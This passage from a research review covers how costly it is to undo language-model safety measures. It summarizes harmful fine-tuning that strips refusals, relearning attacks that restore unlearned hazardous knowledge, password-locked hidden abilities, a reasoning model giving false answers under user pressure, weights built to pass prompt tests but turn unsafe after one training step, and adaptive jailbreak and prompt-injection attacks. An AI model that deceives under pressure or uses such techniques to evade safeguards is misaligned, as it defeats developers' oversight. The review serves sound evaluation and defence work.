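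Safety pretraining in the narrower sense has done better. Maini and others built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, by rewriting part of the pretraining text. They rephrased moderately unsafe web pages as safe text with more context, and turned the worst pages into educational articles and dialogues with refusals. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a model of the same size and design with ordinary pretraining. Both models received the same safety post-training and were then trained for one pass over GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. The average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests rose from 0.2 to 0.8 percent for SafeLM and from 2.6 to 14.2 percent for SmolLM2.

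However, SafeLM is a much weaker model. It averaged 27 percent on four general tests, compared with 48 percent for SmolLM2. On the broadest test it scored 26.6 percent, where guessing gives 25. Some of its apparent safety could come from being unable to write a useful harmful answer. The safety figures also measure accidental damage from training on harmless data, which is an easier test than a deliberate attack.

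For a harder test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers and measured compliance on a separate set of 500 harmful questions. SafeLM complied with 23 percent of them when a fifth of the training data was harmful, and with 41 percent when two-fifths was. Its elicitation cost at a 50 percent threshold is therefore known only to exceed one pass over data that is two-fifths harmful. SmolLM2 complied with 57 percent when only a tenth of the data was harmful. This is the best evidence here that early safety training makes refusals harder to remove, but the training budget was small. The attacks by Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful examples and made three passes.

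Repeating the pretraining for every new model would be extremely expensive, so Shang and colleagues tried to transfer SafeLM's resistance to models that already exist. In their method, a form of distillation, SafeLM acts as the teacher. The student model writes its own continuations of safety-related prompts, and at each token, training moves the student's probabilities p toward the teacher's probabilities q by reducing

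Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ],

where the sum runs over the student's most likely next tokens v. A second objective preserves the student's general ability.

When SmolLM2 was the student, the average attack success rate after the mathematics training was 5.2 percent with distillation and 14.2 percent without, and the student kept its general scores. The benefit was smaller for larger students from another model family. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 11.9 and 16.7 percent.

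These results complicate the case for early training, because the students became resistant after ordinary pretraining. When SmolLM2 learned from the teacher's continuations instead of its own, the rate after fine-tuning was 15.5 percent, slightly worse than with no distillation. Correcting the student on text it would write itself therefore seems to matter a great deal. The choice of teacher also seems to matter a great deal, since a teacher with only ordinary safety post-training left the student at 15.8 percent.

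The transferred resistance soon failed against harmful data. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 51 percent of the harmful questions and the ordinary version with 57 percent, both already past the 50 percent threshold. When a fifth or more was harmful, the two models were about equally harmful after one pass.

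## Cost of relearning what was unlearned or filtered out

Safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge, so that an attacker who gets past every refusal would still have to teach the model the missing material from scratch. Researchers test this by retraining the model and measuring how quickly it recovers the material.

### The relearning test

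Suppose a developer has used unlearning to remove French from the bilingual model. A tester sets aside some French questions, fine-tunes the model on other French text, and asks the questions every few steps. The scores form a cost curve with training steps or examples on the horizontal axis. If the score jumps after ten steps, the French was probably still in the weights.

Relearning is hard to measure because fine-tuning can also teach a model new knowledge. A model that answers correctly after 500 steps may have recovered its old French or learned new French. One remedy is to retrain a reference model that never learned French and see whether it lags behind, as Luo and colleagues did. Another is to train on one set of facts and test on a second set that can't be inferred from the first.

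The cost also depends on the training text, which needn't be the removed material itself. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes tests on TOFU, a standard benchmark in which models learn and then unlearn biographies of invented authors. One of the unlearning methods was gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the text. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, harmless text on the same topic as the biographies didn't bring back the forgotten keywords even after many relearning steps, but harmless text with a similar sentence structure restored them within a few updates. A tester who chose related text by topic alone would have recorded a censored cost and overestimated the unlearning.

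### Testing on facts that nobody could guess

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Had it begun a year later, the original model would have learned 1949 instead. If unlearning truly removes the date, the weights afterwards should be the same in both cases, apart from chance differences in training. In symbols,

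I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. The developer makes the model unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, which the tester splits at random into two sets, T and V. The attacker retrains the model on T, and the tester then asks it about V. Retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V, because knowing when one organization was founded, for example, doesn't help anyone guess when another was. But it can undo a general suppression of such facts. Any fact in V that the model recovers must therefore have been in the weights all along.

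They ran this attack mainly on Llama 3 8B, after three kinds of unlearning. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject and preserves it elsewhere. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Each collection of facts had five groups of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, made up to six passes over T, kept the best result, and calculated

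recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining).

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods, provided the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent. This knowledge included the years of historical events, answers to exam questions and hazardous information. An attacker with 628 examples could therefore recover most of what the developer had tried to remove, without already having those facts.

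The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would correspond to a score of 52.8 percent. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores leaves 27.8 of the original 35 points, so the attack would still have recovered most of the knowledge, about 79 percent.

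Results differed for facts learned in recent fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35 percent for the other two methods, not far from chance. TOFU also tests unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning, so good results on it may overstate how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

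The test can show that unlearning hid the facts but not that it removed them, because if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on T might not expose V. Deeb and Roger tried a milder version of this, training a model to withhold some people's birth years while still giving other people's. The attack still worked in this case, as retraining raised the model's accuracy on the withheld years from 35 to 83 percent. The test also needs facts that have little to do with one another, so it can't be used on skills such as programming or writing French.

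### Turning the curve into a number

The recovery rate describes the end of the attack and leaves out how long it took. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, first published in January, summarize the whole recovery curve instead. Their attacker trains on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU questions for 64 steps, with four examples in each step. After 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, they measure the probability that the model assigns to the forgotten answers, and rescale it:

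y_i = (p_i − p_0) / (p_FT − p_0).

Here p_i is the probability at measurement i, p_0 the probability just after unlearning, and p_FT the probability before unlearning. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The recovery area under the curve (AUC) is the average height of the curve over the seven intervals between measurements:

AUC = (1/7) Σ (y_(i−1) + y_i) / 2, summed over i = 1 to 7.

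A lower AUC means slower recovery. The seven intervals are weighted equally, so the first step counts as much as the last 32. Suppose a model shows no recovery through step 16, then regains half of the lost probability by step 32 and all of it by step 64. Its recovery AUC is 0.14, but an average over the 64 steps would give 0.44. A delay in the first few steps therefore lowers the AUC disproportionately, even though it hardly hinders an attacker who can easily run all 64.

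Tang and Khanna tested SimNPO, an unlearning method based on preference training, on a model with 3 billion weights. Its recovery AUC averaged 0.33 over three runs, and the attack closed 53 percent of the gap within 32 steps. They then added a training term that pushes the model's internal representations of forgotten material away from those of retained material. This reduced the AUC from 0.33 to 0.23 for SimNPO and from 0.38 to 0.13 for gradient difference. It didn't help NPO, a related preference method, whose AUC was already 0.07. They judge that the extra term slows relearning but doesn't prevent it.

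NPO's low AUC makes its unlearning look better than it is. In the paper's main experiments on this model, the average probability of an answer it was meant to forget was still 0.36 after NPO, compared with 0.12 after SimNPO. The rescaling subtracts this starting value, so a method that forgets little can still get a good score. A recovery AUC is therefore easier to interpret alongside the starting probability. The 40 training questions are also among the 400 test questions, so memorizing them alone could raise y to about 0.1.

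### Attacks with and without the forgotten text

Attackers don't always have the forgotten text. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned models on retained TOFU data, on forgotten data, and on both. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a short opening to complete a forgotten answer. The table shows averages for a 3-billion-weight model. The reference model never learned the forgotten biographies, and the last column gives a general usefulness score before the attack.

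| Method | Before attack | Retained data | Forgotten data | Both | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 | 0.384 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.584 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Selective pruning | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.589 |
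| Forget-retain pruning | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.195 | 0.555 |

Every attack recovered some knowledge, whichever method had been used. RMU had the best score before retraining, even lower than the reference model's, but by far the worst after training on both kinds of data.

Forget-retain pruning, which Chen and colleagues designed, resisted the combined attack best. It sets to zero the weights that matter much more for forgotten text than for retained text. They argue that because a weight's gradient is proportional to the activity reaching it, training on retained text can hardly change a weight that receives almost no activity from that text. This argument is weaker when the attacker has the forgotten text, which sends activity through those weights again, and extraction strength did rise to more than twice the reference model's. The pruned model was also noticeably less useful than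 the reference model.

In a test of hacking knowledge with a 14-billion-parameter model, the pruned version didn't recover after training on retained data. Its accuracy went from 42.9 to 41.7 percent, while the RMU version's rose from 47.9 to 55.2 percent. But pruning lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 78.8 to 66.8 percent. The published comparison for this model covers only training on retained data, the weakest kind of attack against this defense.

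Erased facts can even partly return when nobody trains on anything related. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports this for small models from which researchers erased facts one after another. In Qwen2-0.5B, erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower lowered its probability from 95 percent to about 0.01 percent (negative log-probabilities of 0.05 and 8.91). Erasing two unrelated facts afterwards raised it to 0.8 percent (4.85). The model still wouldn't normally state the fact, but a developer could no longer rely on a relearning cost measured before the later edits.

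Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge without retraining the model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) train a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, to recognize text the model has memorized. In a small model that had memorized one sentence, five published unlearning methods left the probe's accuracy at 100 percent. However, when they erased the direction the probe relied on in a separate test on a larger model, the model still recited its memorized text almost as well as before. The probe therefore detects something other than what produces the text, so its success doesn't by itself mean that relearning would take little training.

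### Resistance that comes from damage

An unlearned model can also relearn slowly because the unlearning damaged its general abilities. In the table above, gradient ascent cut the model's usefulness to 0.384, and part of the apparent forgetting was probably this general damage. Training on retained data alone restored usefulness to 0.671 and nearly tripled extraction strength. If the damage had been worse, the attack might have failed and the model would have looked resistant to relearning.

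Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published in September, offer a way to check for this. For each weight, they square the gradient and average it over a set of texts, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They do this before and after unlearning for three sets of texts: the unwanted material, neighboring material that the model should keep, and general text. The relative changes Δ in these sensitivities show how far the effects of unlearning spread. They summarize the spread as

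ρ = Δ(general) / max(Δ(unwanted), Δ(neighboring)).

If ρ is 0.75 or more and the change on general text exceeds 1 percent, the paper calls the unlearning globally destructive. Other results count as partially localized if the unwanted material changed more than its neighbors, and as collateral dominant if it didn't. A change below 1.5 percent everywhere counts as a no-op. The 0.75 threshold comes from a gap in the paper's own data and may not suit other models.

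On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.1 percent for hazardous knowledge, 6.0 percent for neighboring knowledge and 0.2 percent for general text, so it barely counts as partially localized. The model's perplexity on the neighboring text also rose about a hundredfold. Three other methods were classed as no-ops on the same model. A method's class varied with the model and the benchmark, so a developer would have to run the check on each unlearned model.

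Knowing whether unlearning was partially localized or globally destructive helps interpret a relearning cost, though it doesn't measure that cost. Slow relearning is better evidence of removal in the partially localized case, because a globally damaged model may be slow to learn anything. Retraining the model on an unrelated subject would be a useful control. If it learns that slowly too, the resistance isn't specific to the removed knowledge.

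### Relearning to deceive

Unlearning can also target a behavior. In a second paper, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (September 2026), Tang and Khanna studied deception in two reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, one of them QwQ-32B. These models sometimes answer a question correctly when asked plainly, but endorse a wrong answer when the user suggests it and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) are to please the user. QwQ-32B did this, or gave in to similar pressure, on 66.6 percent of the test questions. Unlearning needs to remove the link between pressure and the false answer while preserving the model's knowledge of the fact.

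To break the link between pressure and deception, counterfactual distillation trains a model to give the same answers under pressure that it gave without it. This reduced deception in QwQ-32B to 0.7 percent, but it also taught the model to disregard its instructions more generally. The model kept only 2 of the 30 secrets its system prompt told it to keep, down from 27. A refined method called PACT trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning and decline to follow it, and also includes harmless instructions in the training. With PACT, deception fell to 1.0 percent and the model kept 28 secrets.

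The relearning attacker then trained QwQ-32B on pressured questions paired with deceptive answers, one pair per step. The table shows how often a text-matching program flagged the model's answers to other questions as deceptive. Before any unlearning, the program flagged 71.1 percent of answers.

| Version | Before attack | After 10 pairs | After 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual distillation, separate add-on | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% |
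| Counterfactual distillation, merged | not given | 2.2% and 3.3% (two runs) | 88.3% |
| With a simulated attacker | 3.3% | 4.0% | 85.7% |
| PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | not tested |

The first two rows concern the same unlearning method. Tang and Khanna trained a LoRA add-on and left the original weights unchanged. When the attacker retrained that add-on, ten pairs brought back most of the deception. When they merged the add-on into the weights and the attacker had to start a new one, the model still resisted at ten pairs but had reverted by twenty-five. A new add-on normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so its first few steps change the model very little, which may explain the delay. Stopping the test at ten pairs would therefore have overstated how well the unlearning resists retraining.

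The simulated attacker, borrowed from TAR, had a similar effect. The model resisted relearning deception from ten pairs but not from twenty-five, and tripling the attacker's learning rate brought the deception back with ten pairs. This model also kept only 2 of the 30 secrets. Nobody has yet combined the simulated attacker with PACT, so it is not known whether a model could resist relearning and still follow its instructions.

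The attacker didn't need the questions used in the unlearning, since ten pairs from ten new questions raised the rate for the separate add-on to 78.8 percent. Relearning may be fast partly because deception is easy to teach. When Tang and Khanna trained the original QwQ-32B on the same kind of pairs, it answered deceptively on 44 percent of the questions where it had previously stayed honest, so the gap between reviving the behavior and teaching it is smaller than the relearning results alone suggest. Ordinary further training didn't undo the unlearning, as 100 steps on honest answers to related questions left the rate at 2.2 percent.

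The edit seems shallow. After counterfactual distillation, a probe could still distinguish pressured prompts from neutral ones with at least 93 percent accuracy. The main change was an opposing shift in the model's late layers, which a few gradient steps could plausibly cancel.

### Copying the model into fresh weights

All of these methods edit the weights that hold the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why this is a problem even when the resulting behavior is perfect. They pretrained a 100-million-weight model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's predictions on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically.

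Next they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and kept the attacker's best result at each step. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference model, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. All three behaved almost identically before this fine-tuning, so the difference must come from what the formerly bilingual model's weights still contained.

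In practice, a developer has no such reference model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher for a student with random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those reveal no Korean ability, it has little to learn Korean from, even though the knowledge is still in the teacher's weights. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference model. The results were similar when the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

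The student's resistance to relearning depends on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic test, a teacher that had unlearned with RMU solved only 62 percent of the problems it was supposed to remain able to solve and 6.8 percent of the forbidden ones. A teacher trained to be uncertain about the forbidden problems solved 80 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. The RMU teacher's student was clearly less resistant to relearning.

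Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the weights with random noise N:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβN.

The number α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it regains at least 95 percent of its performance on the retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α erases more and takes longer to repair. To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues use

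robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is performance on the unwanted skill after the relearning attack. This is the position between a floor and a ceiling on an ordinary scale, with the plain unlearned model as the floor and the reference model as the ceiling. It compares performance after a fixed attack, however, and not the number of steps needed to reach a threshold.

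At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model's robustness with 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed to train that model from scratch. For a model whose pretraining took a million GPU-hours, UNDO would take another 600,000 to 800,000. But many developers already distill large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, and unlearning before that step would add little computation. UNDO also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

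The evidence for larger models is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods balanced robustness and usefulness about as well. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show how much more training would have been enough.

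### Leaving the text out of pretraining

A developer who filters unwanted text out before pretraining doesn't have to remove anything later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on hazardous biology, using models with 6.9 billion weights. A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program then passed every pretraining document with fewer than two of these terms, nearly 92 percent of the total. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest, while the two-stage version used a small classifier to review them and return the harmless ones.

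The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and those with filtered data trained on part of it twice to reach that total. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering adds this little computation only if the developer is about to pretrain a model anyway, because an existing model would have to be pretrained again from scratch.

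The relearning attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over the post-training defenses they tested. They note that earlier defenses generally fail within a few hundred steps.

A perfectly filtered model would have the highest relearning cost, but that cost need not be high in every unit. By the 6NT formula, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 12 million TFLOPs. That is about 2,600 times the computation of the small refusal-removal run described earlier, but only about 1/1,800 of the computation for pretraining. A graphics card that sustains 400 TFLOPs per second would finish in about nine hours, which would cost less than $30 at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour. The attacker's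 main difficulty is more likely to be finding 300 million tokens of suitable text and knowing which of it matters.

The ceiling may also depend on the subject. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of protein models was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. This may be because a model learns much of what it needs from the remaining data and can then learn the missing part quickly, as learning English apparently helped with French in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

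O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might supply it. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, offered some protection against this and worked well alongside filtering. But none of the defenses they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant documents.

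## What elicitation cost shows about depth

A model that regains an ability after a few training steps probably never lost it. Much of the evidence on relearning and harmful fine-tuning relies on this inference, and researchers can check it by deliberately hiding an ability and then trying to recover it. They know the ability is there, so a high elicitation cost can only mean that the attack was poor or the ability was well hidden.

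### Abilities behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical prompts for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, for example by including a French dictionary.

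A password-locked model has an ability but is trained to show it only when the prompt contains a password. To make one, researchers fine-tuned a capable model on strong answers to prompts with the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. One model with 7 billion weights learned to write code about as badly as a model with 1 billion without the password in the prompt.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the abilities without using the password. In programming and math, training repeatedly on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than 4. Recovering performance on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorize. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even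 when each had its own password.

One example can't teach a model to program, so the low cost correctly indicates that the model already had the ability. High costs were less reliable indicators. When the training examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their full ability, no matter how many examples they were trained on. With a threshold close to full ability, an evaluator using only these examples would record a censored cost at any budget, even though a few better examples would have unlocked the model.

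The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which suits attackers who can recognize a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the programming ability from up to 32,000 graded answers. It worked less well in math because the locked model was imitating a model that was bad at math, so it gave few correct answers to reward. When the locked model had learned to produce random text, reinforcement learning failed. Removing the same kind of lock therefore took anywhere from one example to more than 32,000 graded answers, depending on what the attacker already had.

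A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually shallow. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models (18 million weights) on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received the lock later. When the lock was added later, more training on it also made it harder to remove. Elicitation cost rose with the depth of the lock, as it should, but the increase was small compared with the effect of the attacker's examples.

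Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made password-locked models more resistant to elicitation by using circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary password-locked model and the circuit-broken one. Steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken model, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have missed an ability the model was known to have. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever the evaluator has the necessary access.

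### Counting parameters and bits

In these experiments the researchers knew what the model could do, but with an ordinary model they have to work out whether an attack elicited an ability or taught it. One possible clue is how little of the model the attacker needs to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) compares pretrained models with fully fine-tuned versions of them. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (individual weights) closed up to half of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed, since carefully chosen parameters might do better than random ones.

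A hundred parameters at 32 bits each can store at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of text. French vocabulary and grammar wouldn't fit in that, so if changing 100 parameters brought back fluent French, the French must have been in the rest of the model.

Inferring deep suppression from a high elicitation cost is less reliable, because an attacker may need to train many parameters either when a defense has hidden an ability well or when the model lacks it. Half of a performance gap can also have a trivial cause. For example, a pretrained model may fail a multiple-choice test because it writes an essay instead of the letter of an answer choice, and learning to write the letter takes very little information. The models in this experiment also had no suppressed behavior to recover, so the counts may not carry over to trained refusals.

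Measuring information directly may work better. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this, the excess description length (EDL). Imagine sending the answers in a training set to someone who has an identical copy of the model and trains it in step with yours. An answer that the model already expects takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. The EDL is the total number of bits sent, minus what the same number of new answers would take once training is over:

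EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n × L_test.

Here ℓ_i is the number of bits for answer i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of answers, and L_test is the average number of bits for a new answer after training.

Suppose the no-French model needs 40 bits for the first French answer, 12 for the second and 10 for each one after that. The first two answers take 32 bits more than they would at 10 bits each, so the EDL is 32 bits. A model that never learned French might start at 200 bits and fall steadily to 10 over 10,000 answers. It would average 105 bits per answer, which is 95 more than the final 10, so its EDL would be 95 × 10,000, or 950,000 bits. If the answers were random, neither model could learn anything from them that would help with new ones, and the EDL would be about zero.

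The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. As the training set grows, the EDL per token keeps falling in elicitation but rises at first in teaching. The best evidence that these differences reflect prior knowledge comes from an experiment in which researchers first taught models a skill such as multiplication in a different notation. Training on the original task then looked like elicitation and required 10 to 100 times less information.

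Donoway and colleagues also report how much information small add-ons such as LoRA can absorb before they perform worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. Training the same number of parameters can therefore involve very different amounts of learning, so it is useful to count bits as well.

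However, the EDL depends on the training method, and the current theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. A defense that slows gradient descent would keep the answers surprising for longer. This would presumably raise the EDL and make elicitation look like teaching, even though the model still had the ability. The results are persuasive for ordinary models, but nobody has shown that the method works on models trained to resist the attacker.

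### Does one cost predict another?

Many evaluators can't fine-tune the model they are testing, and those who can may still want to know how it would hold up against untried prompts. Both groups would benefit if the results of one kind of attack predicted the results of another. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 models, nearly all checkpoints from the eight unlearning methods described at the start. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five using prompts and six altering the weights or internal activity. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the results, so attacks that look very different seem to exploit some of the same weaknesses.

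Fairly mild tampering best predicted how well prompt attacks would work, including removing some of the weights, disturbing the internal activity, and fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. The better of two such fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a separate prompt attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team, on 60 of the 65.

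Tampering results also improved forecasts of the worst prompt attack. With four predictors, the correlation between forecast and result was 0.77 using only other prompt attacks and 0.83 with tampering attacks included. The share of variation explained rose from about 59 to 69 percent.

A model that resists prompt attacks better than another can still be more vulnerable to weight tampering. The best prompt attack raised the biology score by 8 points for a model unlearned with RMU and by 2 for one unlearned with representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking. But the second model was easier to attack by tampering with its weights.

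All 65 models derive from Llama 3 8B, and checkpoints from the same method resemble each other, so the correlations rest on less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would provide. In a similar test of jailbreaks on nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and their main prompt attacks. They also compared scores after fixed attacks. Two attacks can rank the same model as weaker but differ in how much more effort they would need to break the stronger one.

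### Identical answers, different weights

In the worst case, prompting a model can't show how much fine-tuning it would take to elicit a suppressed behavior. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that two models can give the same answer to every possible prompt and yet behave completely differently after one gradient step.

A miniature version shows why. Suppose the last part of a model multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂. In model A both weights are 1. In model B, w₁ is 100 and w₂ is 0.01. Both models return the input unchanged, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, however, and for an input of 1, a small gradient step changes the output by about

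−ηg (w₁² + w₂²),

where η is the learning rate and g measures how strongly the error depends on the output. The bracket is 2 for model A and 10,000 for model B, so the same step moves B's output 5,000 times as far.

Real layers are grids of weights, and a developer can rewrite two neighboring linear layers W₂W₁ as

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

for any invertible grid A. The two copies of A cancel, so the answers don't change, but the choice of A determines where a gradient step will take them. SpecDef uses the same freedom to make fine-tuning fail. Bakman and colleagues use it to choose A so that one step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer. If the layer between the two grids is h numbers wide, a single step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers at once, as Bakman and colleagues state in a short summary of the work. Larger models can therefore hide more.

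The proof assumes some mild technical conditions and enough spare width in the model. It also uses a strict standard of robustness, under which a model must avoid every forbidden answer after a step of any size. Most importantly, it shows only that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them.

In experiments that used a different construction, Bakman and colleagues trained two language models to refuse harmful requests at first but comply after a simulated training step on 32 harmless instructions. Before any real training step, the altered Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers to 95 percent of the requests in a standard test, close to the ordinary model's 97 percent. After the real step, the altered model's rate fell to 9 percent, while the ordinary model's stayed at 97. In a separate test on invented biographies, one training step restored all the facts that an altered model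 had seemed to forget.

The effect depended on the data and the size of the step. A step on other instructions from the same collection also reduced safe answers to 9 percent, and a step on a different instruction collection reduced them to 22 percent. After a step on math problems, 92 percent of answers were still safe. The method didn't work at the smallest of the three step sizes. Bakman and colleagues suspect that milder forms of this fragility may occur naturally, but they don't claim that models become this fragile by accident.

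The correlations in the previous experiment therefore describe models that developers trained in the usual ways, and they could fail for a model designed to pass prompt tests. Fine-tuning tests have a similar gap, because an evaluator who tried only the math problems would have missed the issue.

### When a better attack appears

More generally, a measured cost is only an upper bound on the true cost, and sometimes a very loose one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. The developers of most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and raised the rate above 90 percent for most of them, and from 2 to 96 percent for one. On a subset of the tests, an automated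 search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants in a public competition together succeeded every time.

These results are a strong reason not to trust a cost measured with standard attacks. They are less informative about how far the true costs fell, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power to find out whether a defense could be broken. They argue that a defense that a cluster of graphics cards can break in a day isn't secure in the sense that good cryptography is. That is a reasonable standard for security, but many attackers don't have that much computing power.

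Elicitation cost will also fall as attackers get better tools. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used teams of AI agents to search for prompt injections. All the models they attacked were much less resistant when the agents ran on a more capable model. A cost measured with last year's attacking model is therefore probably too high today, even if the target hasn't changed.

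### When the attack is shared

Sharing an attack spreads the cost of finding it over everyone who uses it. If finding the attack costs F, using it costs u and m people use it, the average cost per person is

F / m + u.

If F is $10,000 and u is $1, a lone attacker pays $10,001. If a thousand people share the attack, they pay an average of $11 each, and those who only copy it pay $1. For open-weight models, the finished attack can be a model that others download and use without further training. For example, one of the nine models in the jailbreak test by Che and colleagues was a public version of Llama 3 8B that someone had already trained to comply with harmful requests.

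The effort of finding an attack matters more for closed models, because the provider can block attacks once they are known. Kurakin and colleagues note that prompt injections from a public competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, although new adaptive attacks still work on Gemini. If a provider blocks each attack soon after it spreads, attackers have to search again each time. Nobody can update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so attackers only have to find a working attack once. Evaluators who report the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it should therefore also report which of the two the provider can raise again after the attack spreads.

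### Training against the test

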